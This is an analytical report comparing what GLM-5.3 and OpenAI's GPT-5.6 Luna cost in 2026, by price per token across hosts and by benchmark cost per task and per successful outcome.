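To offer cached input, a host has to store the results of earlier computation. Keeping them in the GPU's own memory leaves less room for active requests, and moving them to ordinary drives makes them slower to retrieve. Storage costs therefore limit how cheaply a host can sell cached input. Zhou reports that DeepSeek lowered its cached price in September after a new design cut the fast memory needed for saved results to a quarter. Z.ai sells GLM-5.3's cached input at 19 percent of the normal input price, compared with 10 percent for Luna.

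Long conversations cost more to process as well as to store, because the model has to process each new token against all the earlier ones. GLM-5.3 reduces this work with sparse attention, which uses only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Selecting them also takes computation, so the model does it once for every four layers and reuses the selection. According to Z.ai, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the conversation is a million tokens long.

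GLM-5.3 also has a built-in draft layer for speculative decoding. In Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.2, improvements to that layer raised the average number of tokens accepted at a time from 4.56 to 5.47. Both features come with the weights, so they lower costs for every host without giving any host an advantage.

### Z.ai's rising prices

Z.ai's own price for its flagship model rose quickly in early 2026 and then stopped rising. Most of the prices below come from the company's *Pricing* page as of late May.

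| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | $1.20 | $0.24 | $4.00 |
| GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |

Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April at prices 8 to 17 percent above GLM-5-Turbo's. Its input price was about 40 percent above GLM-5's. Z.ai then charged the same for GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (IT之家, 2026) reports that GLM-5.4 also launched at its predecessor's price. Subscription prices rose much more. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) reported on 2 September that the middle tier of the coding plan had gone from 149 to 538 yuan a month.

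When Z.ai raised subscription prices in February, it told customers that demand was growing strongly and that it was spending more on computing power to keep the service stable. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026), which uses another name for Z.ai, adds that investors wanted Chinese AI companies to become profitable sooner. Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices*.

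Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* reports that Z.ai's inference cost per token had dropped 80 percent since the start of the year, while its average selling price had more than doubled. The cost of producing a token therefore does not explain the higher price. Z.ai's gross margin on sales by the token was about 25 percent in the first half of 2026, up from slightly below zero a year earlier.

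These figures are hard to reconcile unless Z.ai began the year selling far below cost or made most of its savings late. If it had been breaking even in January, doubling its price and cutting its costs by 80 percent would have given it a 90 percent margin. By August the margin was probably well above the half-year average, which would leave Z.ai room to lower its price.

Z.ai seems to want the opposite. Its chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, but sees room to charge more for models that can do new kinds of work. This fits Zhou's distinction between DeepSeek, which adds a profit to the cost of providing the service, and most Chinese developers, which look first at where a model stands among its rivals. Other developers were raising prices as well. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes a wider retreat from aggressive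 price competition in August, a week after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent.

### Why hosts copy the list price

Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, argued in an interview with 李 (2026), *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*, that when several companies compete to offer the same open-weight model, basic access becomes interchangeable and its price keeps moving down towards the cost of inference.

Yet several hosts adopted Z.ai's prices. SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* lists the same three figures to the cent, and Doubleword matches Z.ai on input and output prices for real-time use. These companies are unlikely to have identical costs, so they probably didn't base their prices on their own costs.

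Customers can buy GLM-5.3 directly from its developer, Z.ai, so a host that charges more than Z.ai needs to offer something extra, such as faster answers or servers in a particular country.

Hosts probably have different reasons for not charging less. In the example above, a host that rents GPUs at close to $8.99 an hour has almost no room for a discount, because even at full capacity its costs are only 12 cents per million tokens below the list price. A host with cheaper chips could afford to undercut Z.ai, but has little reason to while it can sell all its capacity at full price. In the first weeks after a release, hosts may also not know how fast the model will run under real demand, and copying the developer's price is a reasonable first guess.

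Some sellers may not run the model themselves. The licence lets companies relay requests to a copy hosted elsewhere, and a company that does this pays the other host's price for every token. It would lose money if it charged less than that, however efficient its own systems are.

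## The two models compared by price per token

By early September 2026, most hosts had copied Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3, and Luna was much cheaper for every kind of token. But by late November, at least one host was selling GLM-5.3 for less than Luna had cost when Friar spoke.

### Prices when Friar spoke

CloudPrice, a site that tracks what hosts charge, listed eight sellers of GLM-5.3 on 2 September, six days before Friar's probable speaking date. Seven charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The eighth, FriendliAI, charged $1.26 and $3.96.

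FriendliAI's own pages contradict CloudPrice's lower figures. FriendliAI (2026) gave the usual $1.40 and $4.40 in documentation last edited on 1 September. *GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash Lower Cost per Task in Different Ways* (FriendliAI, 2026), published on 8 September, gives the same prices. CloudPrice's figures are exactly 10 percent lower for all three kinds of token, so they may reflect a discount that FriendliAI does not advertise, or they may be wrong.

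Cloudflare also lists the usual prices. Some sellers charged more, including Qubrid, which added 15 percent to both prices in August.

| Price per million tokens, early September 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GLM-5.3 at most hosts | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| GLM-5.3 at FriendliAI, according to CloudPrice | $1.26 | $0.234 | $3.96 |
| Price at most hosts divided by Luna's | 7 | 13 | 3.7 |

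Luna is cheaper in every column, so the mix of tokens only affects the size of the gap. GLM-5.3 costs 3.7 times as much as Luna if every token is output, and 13 times as much if every token is cached input. One seller on CloudPrice's list charged only $0.14 for cached input, still seven times Luna's price.

### The gap for different kinds of work

For any mix of tokens, the formula is

blended price = c × cached input price + i × input price + o × output price

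where c, i and o are the shares of cached input, input and output. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a comparison of hosts by a firm that tests AI models, uses the 7:2:1 mix, in which Luna costs $0.174 per million tokens. GLM-5.3 costs

0.7 × $0.26 + 0.2 × $1.40 + 0.1 × $4.40 = $0.902

or about 5.2 times as much. At the disputed FriendliAI price it would cost $0.812, or 4.7 times as much as Luna.

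Few companies use exactly this mix. The last three rows below use invented shares for jobs that differ more sharply.

| Work | Cached input, input and output (%) | Luna | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 ÷ Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | 70, 20, 10 | $0.174 | $0.902 | 5.2 |
| Sorting unrelated emails | 10, 85, 5 | $0.232 | $1.436 | 6.2 |
| Writing long reports from short notes | 10, 20, 70 | $0.882 | $3.386 | 3.8 |
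| Long job by an AI agent | 95, 4, 1 | $0.039 | $0.347 | 8.9 |

A company that used a billion tokens a month in the standard mix would pay $174 for Luna and $902 for GLM-5.3. If it used them all to write long reports, it would pay $882 for Luna and $3,386 for GLM-5.3. The ratio between the two prices is smaller for reports, but choosing Luna saves more money because output tokens cost the most.

Reasoning tokens count as output, which brings many jobs closer to the report-writing row. According to FriendliAI's documentation, customers can lower GLM-5.3's reasoning effort but can't turn reasoning off.

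The agent row depends on the host finding and reusing the saved text. In November, Artificial Analysis measured cache hit rates of 95 to 99 percent for most of the GLM-5.3 services it tested, but only 67 to 77 percent for three others. At GLM-5.3's usual prices, a million input tokens cost 31 cents if the host reuses 96 percent of them and 57 cents if it reuses 73 percent, so two hosts with the same price list can charge quite different amounts for the same job.

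### Surcharges and discounts

OpenAI's surcharge for prompts above 272,000 tokens raises Luna's prices to $0.40 for input and $1.80 for output. FriendliAI and Doubleword each list a single set of prices for GLM-5.3, which accepts about a million tokens. If a law firm sent 300,000 tokens of new documents and got back a 5,000-token summary, Luna would cost 12.9 cents and GLM-5.3 44.2 cents. If the firm also stored the documents in OpenAI's cache for later questions, the 25 percent fee for cache writes would raise Luna's bill to 15.9 cents. Most hosts list no separate fee for storing GLM-5.3's input.

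Keeping data in a particular region can also cost more. OpenAI's price list of 12 October adds 10 percent for regional processing of models released since 5 March 2026, which would include Luna. EUrouter, which guarantees that data stays in the European Union, lists GLM-5.3 at $1.91 for input and $9.57 for output on its page *GLM-5.3*. The output price is more than double Z.ai's.

Doubleword and OpenAI both offer discounts to customers who can wait for their results. Doubleword takes half off GLM-5.3's price for batch jobs and a quarter off for a middle option called async, according to its page *GLM-5.3*. OpenAI's batch service accepts Luna jobs, and its October price list includes half-price rates for GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI also halves GPT-5.6 Luna's price for batch jobs, the ratio between its price and GLM-5.3's stays about the same. In the standard mix, GLM-5.3 at Doubleword's batch price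 still costs 2.6 times as much as Luna at its ordinary price.

An even harsher test for Luna is to combine all of its surcharges and compare the result with GLM-5.3 at half price.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna with long-prompt, cache-write and regional charges | $0.55 | $0.044 | $1.98 |
| GLM-5.3 at Doubleword's batch price | $0.70 | $0.14 | $2.20 |

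Luna is still cheaper in every column, though only by 10 percent for output. This assumes that OpenAI doubles Luna's cached input price for long prompts, as it does for GPT-6 Luna. Few customers would face this choice, but it shows that the published extras could not have made Luna the more expensive model in early September.

### How hosts' prices spread out by November

Hosts' prices for GLM-5.3 diverged. On 29 November, Artificial Analysis listed 24 hosts, with blended prices from $0.12 at Multiverse Computing to $2.52 at Scaleway, a 21-fold range. The table combines Artificial Analysis's figures for two hosts with prices from CloudPrice's *GLM-5.3* page as of 17 November.

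| Seller of GLM-5.3 | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing | $0.20 | about $0.02 | $0.64 | $0.12 |
| Wafer | $0.20 | about $0.19 | $1.80 | $0.35 |
| GMI Cloud | $0.70 | $0.13 | $2.20 | $0.45 |
| Weights & Biases | $0.75 | $0.19 | $3.00 | $0.58 |
| Z.ai, Together AI and Databricks | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.90 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $1.68 | $0.312 | $5.28 | $1.08 |
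| Microsoft Azure | $1.75 | $0.325 | $5.50 | $1.13 |

The cached prices for Multiverse Computing and Wafer are estimates calculated from each company's other prices and its blended price. Wafer matches Luna's September price for new input but gives almost no discount for cached input, so in the standard mix it costs twice as much as Luna did.

Multiverse Computing is the exception. Its GLM-5.3 costs the same as Luna did for input, about the same for cached input and little more than half as much for output. In the standard mix, it costs about 30 percent less than Luna did when Friar spoke. If Multiverse Computing already offered that price on 8 September, the claim that Luna was cheaper than GLM-5.3 on every host was false.

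It is not clear when the offer began. Multiverse Computing's *CompactifAI API now powers the leading coding agents* (2026) reports that the company was already selling an earlier Z.ai model in May, so it could have added GLM-5.3 soon after Z.ai released the weights on 25 August. The company is missing from CloudPrice's September list, but that is only weak evidence that the offer had not begun, because the much longer November list also leaves out both Multiverse Computing and Wafer.

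It is also unclear whether Multiverse Computing sells quite the same model. The company specialises in compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multiverse Computing Launches AI Model Compression API on AWS Marketplace* describes a service that offers compressed versions of models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. If the company also compresses GLM-5.3, that could explain why its price is so far below everyone else's, but it has not published enough to show whether it does. Artificial Analysis adds "FP4" to the names of some services that run the model at lower precision, such as Supernova's at $0.41. Multiverse Computing's service has no such label, but lowering precision is only one way to compress a model.

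CloudPrice's November list also shows GLM-5.3 at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts, priced at 7 cents for input, almost the same for cached input, and $1.40 for output. At those prices, the standard mix would cost about 20 cents, slightly more than Luna in September, but sorting the emails would cost 14 cents, compared with Luna's 23. The 7-cent input price is doubtful, because no host that Artificial Analysis tracked twelve days later charged less than 20 cents for input, and CloudPrice's prices for FriendliAI had already differed from FriendliAI's own.

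By then OpenAI was also selling the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, which costs 7.7 cents in the standard mix, with cached input at $0.01 on OpenAI's October list. In late November, Multiverse Computing's price was lower than the old Luna's, but the new Luna was cheaper than both.

### What the largest cloud companies sold

In early September Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered less choice of GLM-5.3 than the long list of smaller hosts suggests.

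Amazon was not yet selling GLM-5.3 when Friar spoke. Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to models, had offered the older GLM-5 since 18 March, according to AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Bedrock added GLM-5.3 on 6 October, four weeks after the talk. AWS's documentation page *Z.AI* now includes the model.

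Microsoft's catalogue included GLM-5.3 by 6 September, but the hosting company Fireworks ran it. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.3* calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. Google Cloud's *GLM models* describes a managed version of GLM-5.2, which customers can use without running their own machines. It is uncertain whether Google also offered a managed version of GLM-5.3 in early September.

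When Bedrock did sell GLM-5.3, it charged more than most hosts. Its November prices were 20 percent above Z.ai's, and Microsoft Azure's were 25 percent above. At Bedrock's price, GLM-5.3 cost 6.2 times as much as Luna had in September. If Friar meant the largest cloud companies, her comparison favoured Luna even more than one with an average host would. However, Microsoft's was the only one of these services known to have been selling GLM-5.3 that week, and its September price is not known.

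AWS gives Z.ai a share of its revenue from GLM-5.3, according to 每经网. The model's licence doesn't require such payments, so the two companies must have agreed on them separately. The payments may account for some of Bedrock's higher price.

AWS lowered its price for Luna on 30 July, the same day as OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). AWS first offered Luna from three American regions. In August it began routing requests across more regions, which it said would give customers more capacity at lower cost, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Azure also sells OpenAI's models and bills for them itself, according to OpenAI's October price list.

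A company may prefer to buy through its existing cloud provider even without a discount. When Bedrock added GPT-5.5, AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) said the price matched OpenAI's own and that customers could count their usage towards existing spending commitments. If AWS treats Luna the same way, a company that has committed to spend a million dollars with AWS can spend some of that money on Luna.

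A customer can also rent machines from a cloud company and run GLM-5.3 itself. CloudPrice lists an AWS machine with eight B300 GPUs at $142.42 an hour, or about $17.80 per GPU, roughly twice the rental price Zhou reported. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for GLM-5 on similar chips, and with the machine always busy, a million tokens would cost about $3.18, compared with 31 cents for Luna. Renting by the hour is the most expensive way to get GLM-5.3 from a cloud company, unless the customer negotiates a much lower rate.

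### Discounts that outsiders cannot see

Negotiated prices are not public, but Doubleword's sales page, *GLM-5.3*, tells customers with large workloads that they can ask for one. A host charging Z.ai's rates would have had to discount them by 81 percent to match Luna's September list price in the standard mix, and by 74 percent for the long reports.

A discount that large would probably have lost money for even one of the largest cloud companies, though a host could accept a loss for a while to win an important customer. OpenAI can also discount Luna privately, and the host would then have to cut its price further.

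## The two models compared by quality and cost per task

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs for a task or how good the result is. On the most detailed independent test of the two models, GLM-5.3 scored eight points higher than Luna but cost roughly 12 to 16 times as much per task in early September. OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was about as good as GLM-5.3 and cost about as much.

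### What the Intelligence Index tests

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same set of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. It scores each reasoning effort separately, so "Luna (max)" and "Luna (low)" have separate scores but are the same model at different settings. Version 4.1.1, current in early September, combined nine tests and used the same weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced for version 4.1 in June.

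| Test | What the model has to do | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Complete professional tasks and hand in the files | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do software and computing jobs by typing commands | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Handle requests from simulated bank customers | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions and avoid false answers | 12% |
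| SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

In the first three tests, the model works as an agent over many steps. These tests make up half the score and are closer than exam questions to what companies buy tokens for, but they are of little use to a company that only wants to sort emails.

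Artificial Analysis has some ties to OpenAI. It supported the company by evaluating the GPT-5.6 models before their release, and since 6 August it has used Luna, at medium effort, to grade three of the tests, which make up 30 percent of the score. A model might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, but there is little room for this because Luna mostly compares answers with a known correct one. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the August update changed most models' scores by less than a point.

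### How cost per task works

To find a model's cost per task, Artificial Analysis multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their list price, adds up the costs for each test, and divides by the number of tasks in that test. It then averages the results using each test's weight in the index. If a test with 75 percent of the weight cost $1.00 per task and another with 25 percent cost $0.20, the model's cost per task would be $0.80.

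Artificial Analysis includes cached input in its cost calculation. It uses live measurements of how often each model's cached input is reused, because the rate during a single test run may not be typical. For GLM-5.3 it uses Z.ai's own prices, which most hosts also charged in early September. The result is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

### Why scores need a version number

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, so the same model can get a very different score a few weeks later, as GLM-5.3 did at max effort.

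| Version of the index | GLM-5.3's score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, August to September 2026 | 60 | $0.68 |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 45 | $2.01 |
| 5, from October 2026 | 32 | $5.01 |

The tasks became harder and longer in that time, while Z.ai kept the model and its prices the same. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, in which an agent can take up to 500 steps to work through the files of a business project. Version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, and version 5 added long tasks in software and scientific research.

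Luna scored 38 at $0.18 per task on version 4.3, so comparing it with GLM-5.3's older figures would be misleading. Luna would appear to score 22 points lower and cost about a quarter as much, but on either version alone, the quality gap is much smaller and the cost gap is much larger.

### Luna and GLM-5.3 in early September

GLM-5.3 (max) scored 60 on version 4.1.1 and cost $0.68 per task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Luna scored 52 at max effort, 50 at xhigh, 47 at high, 39 at medium and 34 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*.

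Luna's cost at max effort takes some working out. It was $0.21 per task at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). All of Luna's token prices then fell by 80 percent, which implies

$0.21 × 0.20 ≈ $0.04

The launch figure comes from version 4.1, however, and the tasks seem to have become somewhat more expensive with version 4.1.1. Sol (max) cost $1.04 per task on the older version. In August, OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20 percent on input and a third on output, which should have lowered the cost to between $0.69 and $0.83. On the newer version it cost $0.95, 14 to 37 percent more than expected. If Luna's cost rose by the same proportion, it was between 5 and 6 cents per task.

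GLM-5.3 therefore cost about 12 to 16 times as much per task as Luna (max), although its tokens cost only 5.2 times as much in the standard mix. Luna cost even less at lower settings. Artificial Analysis measured $0.01 per task at low effort after the price cut, but Luna scored 26 points below GLM-5.3 at that setting.

Eight points is about the difference between one generation of Z.ai's models and the next. GLM-5.2 (max) scored 53, a point above Luna (max), and cost $0.44 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2*. A company satisfied with GLM-5.2's work could have had nearly the same quality from Luna for about a tenth of the cost. This comparison is stronger evidence of Luna's cost advantage than Friar's example because the two models scored almost the same.

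### OpenAI's price for GLM-5.3's quality

OpenAI's counterpart to GLM-5.3 is Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as the company's "flagship model for complex professional work". Friar chose Luna, the smallest tier, so some of the saving came from buying a weaker model.

For a buyer who needs GLM-5.3's quality, the fairer comparison is with what OpenAI charges for a score of about 60. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists Artificial Analysis's results for Sol at each effort level. The costs reflect Sol's promotional price of 21 August, which AWS also adopted that day (*Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

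| Model and effort, version 4.1.1 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol (max) | 61 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 60 | $0.68 |
| Sol (xhigh) | 59 | $0.63 |
| Sol (high) | 57 | $0.43 |
| Sol (medium) | 56 | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 53 | $0.44 |
| Luna (max) | 52 | $0.04 to $0.06 (estimate) |
| Sol (low) | 51 | $0.18 |

Sol (xhigh) cost 7 percent less than GLM-5.3 and scored a point lower, while Sol (max) cost 40 percent more and scored a point higher. On a straight line between those two results, Sol would match GLM-5.3's score of 60 at about $0.79 per task, or 16 percent more than GLM-5.3 cost. The two models are close to tied, since the published scores are rounded and a one-point gap may be much smaller.

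The costs were this close only because of a promotion less than three weeks old. At the earlier prices, Sol (xhigh) would have cost between $0.79 and $0.95 per task, and GLM-5.3 would have been clearly cheaper. The choice of host could also decide which model was cheaper. GLM-5.3 would cost $0.82 per task from a seller charging 20 percent above Z.ai's price, as Amazon Bedrock later did.

OpenAI had a clearer advantage just below the top. Sol (medium) scored four points lower than GLM-5.3 for well under half the cost, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both score and cost. Dubach, who uses the models for writing, research and coding, settled on high effort because the last few points took so much extra money and time.

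### The same models on harder tasks

Version 4.3 came out later in September and, with prices unchanged, made the comparison at equal quality more favourable to OpenAI. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* and *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model and effort, version 4.3 | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task |
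|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol (max) | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 45 | $2.01 | 71,000 | 17.1 |
| Sol (xhigh) | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 | 5.5 |
| Sol (high) | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 | 4.0 |
| Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 | 41,000 | 6.3 |

On this version, Sol (max) scored two points more than GLM-5.3 and cost slightly less, while Sol (xhigh) scored within a point of GLM-5.3 and cost 41 percent less. French-Owen described GLM-5.3 as being on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no rival is both better and cheaper. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that is true on version 4.1.1 but not on this one.

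The $0.18 cost for Luna (max) was measured, not estimated from its launch price. GLM-5.3 cost 11 times as much and scored seven points higher. Both versions therefore support Friar on the two models named in the remark, but they differ on whether OpenAI was also cheaper at GLM-5.3's level of quality.

Version 4.3 is more relevant to a company that runs agents through hundreds of steps, and version 4.1.1 is more relevant to one with shorter jobs. Version 5 cannot resolve the difference between them, because Artificial Analysis now treats GPT-5.6 Sol as outdated and shows no version 5 score for it in *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

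### Where the money and time go

GLM-5.3 generated 71,000 output tokens per task on version 4.3, 73 percent more than Luna. At $4.40 per million, those tokens cost 31 cents, less than a sixth of the $2.01 total. Input cost the other $1.70, and most of it was probably earlier steps of the task that the model had to process again. Luna's output cost 5 cents and its input about 13 cents.

GLM-5.3's input therefore cost about 13 times as much as Luna's, the same as the ratio between their cached input prices. Long agent jobs consist mainly of cached input, so the cost gap per task is much wider than in the standard mix.

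More surprisingly, Sol (xhigh) cost less to use than GLM-5.3 on these tasks, even though its tokens are more expensive in every category and its blended price is $3.08 per million tokens, compared with $0.90 for GLM-5.3. Sol wrote less than a third as many output tokens, and its input cost about 78 cents per task, less than half of GLM-5.3's. GLM-5.3 probably took more steps to do the same work and reread its history each time.

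Luna was also faster, at 110 tokens per second and about six minutes per task, compared with 58 tokens per second and 17 minutes for GLM-5.3. The task times cover only token generation, including reasoning, and exclude the initial wait and any delays in the tools an agent uses. Speeds also vary with demand. GLM-5.3 had run at 90 tokens per second in August, and Luna (max) later reached 159.

For a short question, however, Luna (max) was slower. It took 178 seconds to begin its answer, a long wait in a chat window, while GLM-5.3 took 37 seconds. At high effort, Luna began in about 10 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*, which uses version 4.3.2, a minor revision.

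Lowering Luna's effort setting also saves most of its cost. On that revision, Luna scored 37 at $0.18 per task on max, 35 at $0.09 on xhigh, 32 at $0.04 on high and 25 at $0.02 on medium. Going from max to xhigh halves the cost and loses two points, while going from high to medium saves only $0.02 per task and loses seven.

### Which jobs Luna does worse

The seven-point gap on version 4.3 hides large differences between individual tests.

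| Test, version 4.3 | Luna (max) | GLM-5.3 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12% | 42% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 50% | 62% |
| SciCode | 54% | 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 42% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 84% | 80% |
| CritPt | 21% | 19% |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 24% | 11% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1489 | 1667 |
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | 1339 | 1513 |
| AA-Omniscience (−100 to 100) | −10 | 14 |

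Terminal-Bench alone accounts for three of the seven points. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many of the benchmark's tasks as Luna, and slightly more than Sol (max), which completed 39.9 percent according to Artificial Analysis. Luna was much closer to Sol at launch on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, where it scored 75 to Sol's 80. Luna, the smaller model, seems to keep up with Sol on ordinary programming but fall behind on harder work.

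Luna was ahead in reading long documents and in physics. Its lead on GDP.pdf may come from its ability to process images. Artificial Analysis gives models both the text and pictures of the pages where possible, but GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so it may miss information in charts or badly scanned tables. A company that mostly processes PDFs could get better results from Luna at a lower cost.

The two ratings come from comparisons in which AI judges pick the better of two pieces of work. They use the Elo system from chess, so GLM-5.3's 178-point lead on GDPval-AA means that judges would prefer its work to Luna's about 74 percent of the time.

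AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. Luna's negative score means it gave more wrong answers than right ones on these difficult factual questions. GLM-5.3 gave more right ones, which matters if nobody checks the answers.

The developers' own tests add little to the comparison between Luna and GLM-5.3. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Sol on computer security. The two were nearly level at finding flaws (84.5 and 83.6 percent on CyberGym), but Sol was far better at exploiting them (76.5 percent to GLM-5.3's 54.4 on ExploitBench). OpenAI reported in July that Luna beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99 percent lower cost. Fable 5 was well ahead of Luna on Artificial Analysis's index that month, so a buyer can't assume that a model that wins one test will win another.

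### The cost of a successful outcome

Several weeks before the conference, in a post about the July price cuts quoted by Constellation Research, Friar argued that "the cost of a successful outcome" was a better measure for companies than token prices. It includes mistakes, repeated attempts, staff supervision and time as well as the token bill. Customers use tokens to get a support issue resolved or a contract reviewed.

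A simple formula captures most of this:

cost per success = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

The model cost and checking cost are per attempt. The formula assumes that someone checks every attempt, catches every failure and has the model try again until it succeeds. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time then needs an average of about 1.7 attempts (1/0.60), and the company pays for the tokens and the checking each time.

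Suppose Luna succeeds 60 percent of the time at $0.04 per attempt, and GLM-5.3 succeeds 70 percent of the time at $0.68. The costs come from version 4.1.1, but the success rates are invented.

| Checking cost per attempt | Luna, cost per success | GLM-5.3, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.07 | $0.97 |
| $1.00 | $1.73 | $2.40 |
| $3.80 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| $10.00 | $16.73 | $15.26 |

If a program can check the result for almost nothing, Luna is about 15 times cheaper. The two models cost the same when checking costs $3.80, and above that GLM-5.3 is cheaper. For a reviewer who costs the company $60 an hour, $3.80 pays for just under four minutes. A person can check an email label much faster than that, but reviewing a contract takes far longer.

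The general formula for the break-even point, with *m* for each model's cost and *p* for its success rate, is

break-even checking cost = (p_Luna × m_GLM − p_Luna-rival × m_Luna) / (p_Luna-rival − p_Luna)

where "Luna-rival" stands for GLM-5.3. With the numbers above, this gives (0.408 − 0.028) / 0.10 = $3.80. The result is very sensitive to the difference in success rates. If GLM-5.3 succeeded 62 percent of the time instead of 70, checking would have to cost more than $19 before it paid to switch. If Luna's rate were 40 percent and GLM-5.3's 70, the break-even point would fall to 81 cents. Using the costs from version 4.3 with the original success rates raises it to $10.80.

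Index scores should not be used in this formula, because Luna's score of 52 does not mean that it succeeds at 52 percent of tasks. The index mixes exam results with converted ratings and credits models for avoiding false answers. Some tests also award partial credit. On AutomationBench-AA, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent but completed every part of the job without breaking a rule in only 41.6 percent of cases. A company has to measure success rates on its own work.

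Terminal-Bench scores come closer to a true success rate, because a job counts as a success only if it passes every check. If each job cost the average for version 4.3 and checking the results were free, Luna would cost $1.50 per success and GLM-5.3 would cost $4.79. Luna would be cheaper per success despite failing 88 percent of the time, but GLM-5.3 would become cheaper once checking cost more than about 55 cents per attempt.

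Retries are also less useful than the formula implies. A model that fails a job once is more likely to fail it again, and Luna may be unable to do some jobs in any number of attempts. The company then pays for several failures before giving the job to a stronger model or a person. Dubach similarly found that Kimi K3's lower token price did not help when the model needed more retries or never finished. Dubach also had trouble with Sol, which sometimes kept revising its plan instead of making the requested change.

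How a company divides work between models can change the success rate. OpenAI suggests having Sol resolve the uncertain parts of a coding job and write the plan, then having Luna make the well-specified changes and run the tests. Luna's share is easier than the whole job, and the company pays Sol's price for only part of the work.

Undetected failures add another cost. If reviewers miss one failure in ten and each missed failure costs the company $100, then at the invented success rates, missed failures would add an average of $4 per attempt with Luna and $3 with GLM-5.3. The $1 difference is more than the 64 cents the company saves by choosing Luna.

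## Cheaper Chinese models and the price cuts that followed

Thirteen days before Friar spoke, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that costs about a ninth as much per token as GLM-5.3. Both it and a July model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, were cheaper than Luna for most mixes of tokens. Friar's claim about GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't hold for Chinese open-weight models in general, though many of them did cost more than Luna. Two weeks after the talk, OpenAI released a new Luna that was cheaper than some of the models that had undercut the old one.

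### GLM-5.3-Flash's price per token

Z.ai's list price for GLM-5.3-Flash is $0.15 per million tokens for input, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output. According to IntuitionLabs, a launch offer halved those prices until 9 September. *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) lists the discounted rates as $0.075, $0.015 and $0.25. The offer was still running when Friar spoke, so anyone buying directly from Z.ai paid less than Luna's price for every kind of token.

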